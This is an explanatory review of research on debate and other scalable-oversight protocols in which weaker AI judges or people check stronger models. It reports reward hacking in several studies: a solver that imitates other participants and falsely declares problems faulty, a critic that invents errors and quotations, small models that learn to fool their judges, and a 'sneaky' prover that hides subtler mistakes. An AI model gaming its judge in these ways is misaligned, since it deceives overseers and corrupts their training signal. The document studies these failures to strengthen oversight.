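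Before voting, a judge could also go through a checklist of questions, such as what evidence supports each accusation, whether the conclusion follows from it, and whether the other side has answered the main objection. Liu and colleagues take the idea from work on courtroom judges by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, who found that judges often rely on intuition and recommended more structured ways of deciding. According to Liu and colleagues, such methods have made different judges' decisions more alike. But decisions can become more alike without becoming more accurate, and if a checklist leads every judge to make the same mistake, it makes the jury easier to exploit. Liu and colleagues did not test checklists, and they say the idea needs further evaluation before anyone uses it in AI debates.

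Physical evidence seems the most promising lead, but its advantage came almost entirely from one story. Among the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, 77% of the 56 who relied mainly on physical clues were right, compared with 46% of the others.

| Story | Relied on physical evidence, right | Relied on something else, right |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond necklace | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
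| Missing quarterback | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| The other two stories | 2 of 3 | 51 of 129 (40%) |

In the necklace story, heel marks in the carpet revealed the culprit, so people who focused on them were likely to be right. The 13 people who focused instead on who had the opportunity tended to accuse the colonel, and only 2 of them were right. In the quarterback story, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. The other two stories offered so little physical evidence that hardly anyone mentioned it. Relying on physical evidence didn't protect people from manipulation either, since 31 of the 45 people who relied on it in a manipulated debate sided with the manipulated speaker.

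A general instruction to look for physical evidence would therefore help only when the truth leaves a physical trace. In other cases, it might lead judges to overvalue an irrelevant object because it is concrete. A better test would give the instruction to randomly chosen judges across many stories, including some where the physical clues point to the wrong person.

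## What happens when models are trained to win a weaker AI's verdict?

Training a model through debate takes more verdicts than a company could get from people. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained very small models on school arithmetic problems. Each training step needed verdicts on 64 answers, and each run had at least 150 steps, so a run needed at least 9,600 verdicts. If a person spent three minutes on each, as the story raters did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a single run would take at least 480 hours of judging. Wang did 42 runs, and companies train far larger models for far longer.

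Researchers therefore use a weaker AI model as a stand-in for a human judge. Weaker models may also be realistic judges themselves. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect companies to use their current models to reward the next ones, partly because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far too many for a person to judge quickly.

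### Does debate help a weaker AI judge?

Training models to win debates makes little sense unless debate improves the judge's verdicts. Khan and colleagues had shown that it did when the judge couldn't see the story being debated, but not on exam questions with no hidden text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared protocols on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

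Debate beat consultancy on every task when consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the judge did even better when it read the text itself. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave a small advantage or none. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is partly because models are trained much more on answering questions than on judging debates.

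In another test, the consultant chose which answer to defend. It convinced the judge as often when it chose a wrong answer as when it chose a right one. Training a model on such a judge's verdicts would not favor right answers, so it could reinforce mistakes the model already made. When an opponent attacked the chosen answer, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones.

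*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) then examined when debate helps if nothing is hidden. In its version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. After further speeches from both, a weaker model from the same company decides whether the answer is correct. The critic can agree with the answer, so neither side has to defend a position it would reject.

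They scored the judges with *macro-F1*, which gives a low score to a judge that agrees with everything. F1 for the verdict "correct" is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the answers the judge called correct that were correct, and recall R is the share of the correct answers that the judge called correct. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the same figure for the verdict "incorrect". If 60.8% of answers are correct and the judge calls every answer correct, its accuracy is 60.8%, but its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

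Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), a later post about the same project. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 under four protocols.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Answer and one critique | Full debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.766 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.615 |
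| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.535 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 | 0.682 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.541 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.777 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.741 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy there. The answer-only column is a tougher comparison, because a consultant who keeps defending its answer can make the judge worse. On maths, the larger Qwen judge's score fell from 0.641 to 0.535 when it also heard the consultant's defence. Answer-only judging is also closest to how a company would normally use an AI judge. Full debate beats it by 5 to 19 points in four pairings and does not really improve on it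 in the other four. A single critique works about as well as a full debate.

One reader of the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, and that a critic who is free to agree is just part of a more elaborate grading system. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. Debate still beat consultancy by 5.8 to 14.3 points in the five pairings. This answers the objection about macro-F1 but not the one about the critic, which matters more for training.

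Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. On code and logic, both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and both failed in the two where it didn't. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, these five pairings cannot show how much each condition matters.

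The later results cast some doubt on how carefully even the successful judges checked. The larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains part of the gap, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably often just copying the critic. That can work if the critic has no reason to mislead the judge, and these critics had none because they weren't rewarded for winning. If training rewards a critic every time the judge rejects an answer, the critic can easily exploit a judge that copies it.

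### Training debaters to win

In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported the first clear gain from training debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and argued about the hidden stories from earlier experiments. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained to imitate people's verdicts in those experiments. It was more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it could not see the story.

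At each turn, a debater wrote two versions of its speech and the debate continued from both. Training then favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same debaters before this training, even though nobody told the debaters which answers were right. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

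Training led debaters to quote 96% more words from the story and consultants to quote about 70% fewer. Of what the trained consultants quoted in their second speech, 98% had already appeared in their first. The debaters' skills also carried over better to a different judge, which suggests that they had learned to argue well in general, while the consultants had learned what worked on one particular model.

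However, the debaters' replies to each other added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read arguments for both sides from consultants who hadn't seen each other's work, and 77% with debate. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the evidence for both answers, as in some of the earlier experiments with hidden stories.

Developers mainly want the trained model to give right answers, and a more accurate judge is only a means to that. The newer experiments therefore let the model propose its own answers and measure whether they improve.

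Because full training is expensive, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated it in 2026 with best-of-N sampling. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which cost about $500. A weaker open model then judged them. This procedure can favour solutions that stand up to criticism. Suppose the judge gives one solution a 90% chance of being right, but the strongest critique lowers this to 30%. A second solution starts at 70% and falls only to 60%. The judge would pick the first solution without the critiques, but the second after reading them.

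On programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. A rebuttal round helped further on programming and logic puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs in Lean, where giving the solver more thinking time helped more than debate.

Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference compared with using ordinary ones. If this holds, developers could use a fixed critic, which is much easier to manage than one that learns alongside the solver. But the main results cover only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment says its method could miss a small benefit. Selecting critiques this way, known as best-of-N, is also a milder test than training, because a model in training can learn a new trick and repeat it on every question.

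### Alice solves and Bob criticises

The fullest training experiment comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The other model started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Each round of training worked like this:

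1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. If a share r of the votes goes to Alice, she earns r and Bob earns 1 − r. With six votes out of eight, she earns 0.75 and he earns 0.25.

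Alice and Bob can each reason privately first, and the judge never changes. The researchers compared this debate setup with ordinary RLAIF, which leaves Bob out, and with a version that replaces the judge with an answer key. The debate and RLAIF versions used the answer key only to measure results.

To track how well the judge was doing, they used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and TN the wrong answers it rejects. Then:

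MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. At first the judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.66. Later in training she still gives 60 right answers, but the judge accepts 58 of them and 34 of the wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.64 to 0.92, while the MCC falls to 0.21. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

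| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems, % |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.63 |
| Judge with Bob's critique (debate) | 74.74 |
| Answer key | 77.30 |

Training with debate peaked 2.11 points above RLAIF, which trains on a judge's verdicts, and training on the answer key peaked 4.67 points above RLAIF. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap (2.11 / 4.67) between RLAIF and training on the answer key.

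That percentage is less precise than it looks because only one run used the answer key, compared with four for debate and three for RLAIF. Debate would have closed 37% of the gap if the answer key's true peak were one point higher, and 57% if it were one point lower. The paper also gives a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's, but notes that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

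The results after the peak matter more. With RLAIF, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its highest point, and the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer. On a real task without an answer key, a developer could not see the peak and would not know when to stop training. A protocol that holds its accuracy is therefore much safer than one that reaches almost the same peak and then gets worse.

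Alice also learned more slowly in the debate runs. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could delay judge hacking as well as progress, so an RLAIF run at the same low rate would make the comparison cleaner.

### What Alice and Bob learned

Without an opponent, Alice learned to win over the judge in ways that had nothing to do with mathematics. She adopted an authoritative tone, declared some problems faulty, and inserted text that imitated other participants in the process. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such imitations. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

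Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training problems, and the results help explain why such tricks spread so fast. Gains from training with the answer key carried over to new problems much less well than before, but Alice's ability to convince the judge carried over almost as well. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem. If so, even a few training questions on which the judge is easy to fool could do a lot of damage.

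Alice did not develop the same tricks when she had an opponent, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which was useful, but he also learned to make mostly unhelpful quibbles about the wording of problems. His default instructions were to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but almost never by the end, because he earned a reward only when the judge rejected Alice's answer.

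Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not much troubled by Bob's dishonesty, because after training a developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues his side as strongly as he can, whatever the facts, and they consider the protocol successful if this improves Alice's answers. It bothers them more that many of his critiques relied on capital letters and dramatic claims of fatal errors, which suggests that he was exploiting the judge as well as helping it.

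The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers, to see whether training would overcome a bad starting point. Training still raised her accuracy to roughly the usual peak. This is a mild test, as the paper acknowledges, because an instruction is much easier to train away than a habit learned in earlier training.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this judge, RLAIF did worst, debate did better, and debate in which Alice could reply to Bob did best. With the reply, her accuracy came close to what ordinary debate had achieved with the normal judge. The reply gave no advantage with the normal judge.

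The weakest judge gained most from a longer exchange, which is the result closest to what debate's inventors hoped for. In that exchange, though, Bob made up errors and quotations, and Alice answered with emphatic accusations. Kenton and colleagues say the judge still seemed to pay more attention to mathematical detail after the reply. Elasky and colleagues had found that extra speeches added nothing, but they measured single verdicts from models that had not trained against the judge. A reply may be more useful once critics have learned to bluff.

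Other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking which was better led to judge hacking sooner than asking about one solution. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. In preliminary tests, a fixed critic that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than no critic. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that a fixed critic was as good as an optimised one. A possible explanation is that a model in training has thousands of chances to learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas best-of-N selects only once.

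### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward for going over. The researchers added this rule after early tests in which his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, because when the judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong answers both earn close to zero reward and she has nothing to learn from.

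Part of Bob's advantage comes from the order of play. Alice has to write a solution that will survive any objection, while Bob reads it before he responds and needs only one objection that works. The rest of his advantage comes from the judge's preference for longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

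A word limit is a crude solution, because it restricts honest critiques too. All three limits gave similar results on these problems, perhaps because a mistake in competition mathematics is often in a single line that Bob can point to. In the forty-page proof, he could explain the wrong sign on page 31 in twenty words. But if the flaw were a misused specialist theorem, 150 words might not be enough to explain it to the editor.

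Even a critic that knows more than the judge, as Elasky and colleagues require, may struggle to persuade it. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob, the critic, for convincing the judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong. He improved only slowly, although he could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones when rewarded directly for doing so. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely.

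### A training experiment with a worse outcome

In another 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, with a weaker AI as the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to make false objections and judge hacking got worse during training.

The solver's accuracy can improve even while the critic is fooling the judge. In an invented example, the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and harsh critiques lower these figures to 20% and 5%. The judge now rejects four right answers in five, so its verdicts are useless to anyone who wants to know whether an answer is correct. But it still accepts right answers four times as often as wrong ones, so the solver is rewarded for being right and can keep improving.

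Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and they had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Easy problems give a critic few real errors to attack. If the solver is right 95% of the time, a critic that attacks only real errors can win at most 5% of debates, and it can win more only by getting the judge to reject right answers. That limit rises to 35% if the solver is right 65% of the time.

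The DeepMind team also used more capable models and retrained all of the model's parameters. But their early tests suggest that the critic's word limit was at least as important, because without it their critic also dominated the game on harder problems with stronger models. The two experiments may therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the solver can improve and that the critic will exploit the judge if it can. No experiment has yet varied the difficulty, the models and the word limit separately to measure how much each contributes.

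### How good does the judge have to be?

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang tested whether the problem depends on the gap in ability between the two or on the quality of the judge itself. In the experiment, which did not involve debate, two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned to solve school arithmetic problems using rewards from a judge. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged.

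The table shows the results for the smaller model. It got 33% of new problems right before training.

| Judge | Answers accepted before, % | Accepted after 150 steps, % | Answers right after 150 steps, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62 | 100 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68 | 100 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 91 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57 | 91 | 25 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59 | 94 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 88 | 30 |
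| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 58 | 33 |

Training the smaller model to win a judge's approval raised approval under every judge without improving accuracy. Rewarding it with the answer key brought no detectable gain either, so the judges don't explain the lack of progress. They may well explain the drops in accuracy, since accuracy stayed at 32% after 150 steps with the answer key. The larger model gained about five points from the answer key and nothing detectable from the judges.

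Wang measured how badly a model had fooled its judge by calculating (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀), where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at the start and F is the share it accepted later. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 26.5% to about 86%, which gives (0.86 − 0.265) / 0.735, or about 0.81. This means the model had learned to get past the judge in about four-fifths of the cases where the judge would originally have caught it.

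Across 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up less badly fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). A larger lead over the model did not reliably protect them. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, yet the smaller model reached the halfway point on this measure 3.5 times sooner. Still, Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to formally separate the two explanations.

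This does not refute the DeepMind team's claim, because they trained a model that became better than its judge, while Wang mostly tested judges that were more capable than the model. The only judge smaller than its model solved the problems about as well as the model did. Wang's experiment does show that a judge can be more capable than a model and still fail to supervise it. In one wrong answer that the strongest judge accepted, every step was correct until the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A critic could have pointed out this error in a few words, but nobody has tried adding one to this experiment.

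### From AI judges to people

People and AI judges differ in some of their weaknesses. Imitating another participant, which worked well for Alice, would probably not fool an attentive person for long. People also notice when a trick is repeated, while the judge in these experiments never learned from one debate to the next. But length, confidence and technical language can influence people too. People also get tired, so a critic that wins by producing more text than the judge can check might do even better against them.

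Results from AI judges can also mislead in the other direction, because a protocol that fails with a weak AI judge might still work with a human one, as the experiment by Carro and colleagues suggested. Elasky and colleagues' two conditions are easy to test on people before any training. Researchers would take questions with known answers and check whether the critic is better than the human judges at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judges change their verdicts for good objections but not bad ones.

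Training an AI judge to imitate people, as in the 2024 experiment with hidden stories, brings human judgement back into the process. But it also gives debaters both the errors people make and the errors the model makes in imitating them to exploit.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton think humans should instead design the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the protocol, and leave individual verdicts to AI. The word limit is one such improvement, which the researchers introduced after seeing that the critic had come to dominate the debates. But they could see this clearly because they had an answer key. Without one, they could not have calculated the judge's MCC or known that accuracy was falling. The critic's win rate would not have been enough, since a critic might also win nearly every debate because the solver is bad.

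Some warning signs, such as the judge's evaluations getting shorter, can be spotted without an answer key, but they are not very reliable. With the weakened judge, evaluations got shorter under every protocol, including the one that worked best.

Debate is most needed for questions that have no answer key, such as whether a research plan is promising or a summary is fair. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models on such questions and using a much stronger AI judge, which plays no part in the training, to measure whether the answers improve. This would catch tricks that work only on the weaker judge used in training, but not those that also work on the stronger one. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones when no calculation can settle the question. Human experts could check a sample of the answers, but they may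 disagree with one another on such questions.

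## Would a critic, a proof or a co-operative exchange serve the judge better?

Debate rewards a system for winning, and critics trained that way have learned to win with false objections as well as true ones. Four other protocols avoid this contest, but they differ considerably in how much work they leave the judge.

| Protocol | What earns a reward | What the judge does unaided | What researchers measured |
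|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Critiques that people rate highly | Decides whether each reported flaw is real | Flaws found with and without the critic |
| Prover-verifier game | Solutions that convince a small AI checker and suit the writer's assigned role | Reads a single solution and looks for mistakes | How well hurried people judged the solutions |
| Interactive proof | Nothing, because the model is already trained | Picks checks and carries them out | Mathematical bounds, plus simulations with AI judges |
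| Co-operative exchange | Nothing, because the advisers simply follow instructions | Accepts the advisers' agreed answer or chooses between two | Accuracy of AI judges |

### Critics that report flaws to a rater

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid raters to find flaws in answers, with or without critiques from a model. Raters with the critiques reported more flaws at every level of severity, although the biggest increase was in minor ones. They took about the same time and gave the answers lower ratings. They edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used, which could mean that the critiques were good or that the raters didn't examine them closely.

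Two years later OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in programs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to a program that ChatGPT wrote, and records what it is.
2. The same contractor ranks several critiques of the altered program.
3. OpenAI uses these rankings to train the critic through RLHF.

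A person rating critiques may not know whether an obscure objection is correct. The added bug solves this problem by giving raters a known error to look for, and they agreed with one another more when they had one. Critics trained without the added bugs did much worse in automated tests.

CriticGPT found far more of the added bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

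Critics also report bugs that don't exist. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off by generating 28 critiques, adding a bonus to each one's reward-model score for every passage it criticises, and choosing the critique with the highest total. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique wins 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers don't know which bonus would be best for training, because finding out would require a full set of human ratings for each one.

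People can remove some of the false alarms. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than those people wrote alone. So a person with a critic seems better than either alone, at least for short programs with bugs that are easy to point to. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread over many lines.

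They also ran the critic on training answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of the "flawless" answers by a similar amount. This comparison overstates the critic's effect on raters, since the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had already reported a problem. Some second raters may also have trusted the critic too much.

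That risk appears in other research on AI assistance. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could bias ratings in new ways, and that consistent biases could harm training. They did not train a model on the assisted ratings to see whether its answers improved.

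### Solutions written for a weaker checker

A developer can also train the model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by showing why this might be necessary. They trained a model on school arithmetic problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately as training went on.

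The researchers then trained the large model, the *prover*, alongside a much smaller *verifier*. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should convince the verifier of correct solutions, and in the sneaky role of wrong ones.
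3. The prover's solutions join the verifier's training examples, and both models start again from their original state.

Each prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for its solution is above the average for that problem. For a solution that scores 0.8 above average, the helpful prover gets 0.8 if the solution is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong, and the sneaky prover gets the reverse. Either prover gets −1 for a solution that scores at or below average. The helpful prover is therefore penalised more for a correct solution that scores at or below average than for a wrong one that scores 0.8 above it.

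Surprisingly, the training worked less well when it rewarded correctness first. The researchers suspect that the two roles then quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart by style without learning to spot mistakes.

Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as before training and correct much more often, though still less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They suggest that having one model solve the problem as well as it can and another rewrite the solution for people might avoid much of the tax.

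The sneaky prover also learned to make subtler mistakes, and contractors caught fewer of them in a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. A judge therefore cannot assume that a clear solution is right. The method makes honest work easier to check, but it still relies on the developer to deploy a model that behaves like the helpful prover.

The method also relies on an answer key. In another version, the prover had no assigned role and earned only the verifier's score, as in ordinary RLHF. The verifier became harder to fool in some ways, but how well people judged the solutions did not change significantly. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiment. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

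### A proof that a person checks in pieces

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who can ask questions before deciding. Zhang and colleagues adapt this to a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes.

In their example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that sessions with the same speaker don't overlap, and picks one at random. The AI system supplies the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it only after enough checks have passed.

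The guarantee depends on two limits:

- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly.
- 1 − c is the highest probability that the person carries out a check wrongly, so c is the lowest probability of doing it correctly.

A false claim fails a check if the person does the check correctly and it exposes the error. The probability of this is at least c(1 − q), so the claim passes with a probability of at most 1 − c(1 − q). The probability that it passes all n checks is at most (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ, whatever the AI system says. A true claim passes all n with a probability of at least cⁿ, if the AI system always supplies what the check needs.

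The table shows these bounds for checks that catch a false claim half the time (q = 50%).

| Checks | False claim accepted, at most, if c = 95% | True claim accepted, at least, if c = 95% | False claim accepted, at most, if c = 99% | True claim accepted, at least, if c = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 50.5% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 85.7% | 12.9% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77.4% | 3.3% | 95.1% |
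| 8 | 0.6% | 66.3% | 0.4% | 92.3% |

Human mistakes here reduce the acceptance of true claims more than they weaken protection against false ones. The bounds are pessimistic, though, because they are calculated as if every mistake led to the wrong verdict.

Splitting a review into small checks helps only if they are much easier than one large check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. A person can redo the whole multiplication, or do five short calculations with random numbers, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. With the same total effort, the five short checks accept at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones, which meets both targets. The bounds for the full multiplication are 6.2% and 93.8%,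 so it misses the first target.

But the researchers assumed how hard each task is for a person. If they halve the mental load they assumed for the full multiplication, its bounds become 3.4% and 96.6%, and it meets both targets too.

As with obfuscated arguments, random checks rarely find a single flaw among many parts. Suppose one of 100 schedule requirements fails and the organiser does 90% of checks correctly. A false claim then has up to a 99.1% chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.01) of passing each random check. It could take 332 checks to bring the chance of passing them all below 5%, so going through the whole list would be quicker. In a debate, an opponent who knew which requirement failed could point the organiser straight to it.

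Nobody has tested this protocol on people, but an older experiment had discouraging results. According to Zhang and colleagues, when Saunders and others (2020) showed each judge only one step of an argument, judgements of the steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The simulations used a second AI model as the verifier, with free questioning in place of random checks and a fixed threshold. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers that a stronger model deliberately defended. It accepted 9.1% when the stronger model was also instructed to be convincing and knew that the verifier was smaller. On harder questions, asking questions didn't help because the verifier could not judge the replies. It accepted 32.1% of the stronger model's wrong first answers and 25.0% of its right ones, even though the stronger model had no instruction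 to deceive.

### Proofs that need only a few human judgements

*How to Avoid Debate* assumes people's judgements are correct and tries to minimise how many are needed to check a single adviser's proof. For example, a contract might have 10,000 passages that each need a human judgement. If the overall verdict would stay the same with errors in up to 1% of these judgements, a lying adviser has to misreport more than 100 of them to change it. Someone who checks 300 random passages then has about a 95% chance of finding at least one lie, and the same number of checks would be enough for a million passages.

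If one wrong judgement can reverse the verdict, random checks will rarely catch that error. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-adviser protocol of this kind can cover every task. Their paper suggests making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people.

The adviser could also report true answers to the wrong questions, which is hard to detect when later questions depend on earlier answers. The protocol therefore requires the adviser to send a *checksum*, a short number calculated from its full list of questions and answers, before the verifier picks any to check. This limits how much the adviser can change the list later.

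*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a related idea on just 50 images, chosen to be robust to errors. It restores the adviser to a saved state before every query, much as cross-examination uses saved copies. On the largest tasks, the verifier did less work than calculating the answer directly would have taken, but the adviser did about 60 times as much. The tasks were also so simple that the verifier could have estimated the answer without the adviser, using about as many queries.

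### Two advisers who try to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace debate with something closer to mediation:

1. Two AI advisers answer a question separately, and the exchange begins only if they disagree.
2. Each adviser identifies the *crux*, the particular premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
3. Each then keeps its answer or switches to the other's.
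4. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange and gives an answer.

For the forty-page proof, the crux would be the sign on page 31. If both advisers worked through that line honestly, the one defending the proof should change its mind.

Jiang and colleagues' method assumes that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate is similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. That seems too generous to their method, because debate gives one adviser a reason to expose the other's lies, while an adviser in their method may give in to a persuasive liar.

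They tested the method on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where exactly one adviser was right at the start. Two weak AI models served as judges. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over three sets of questions and both judges.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
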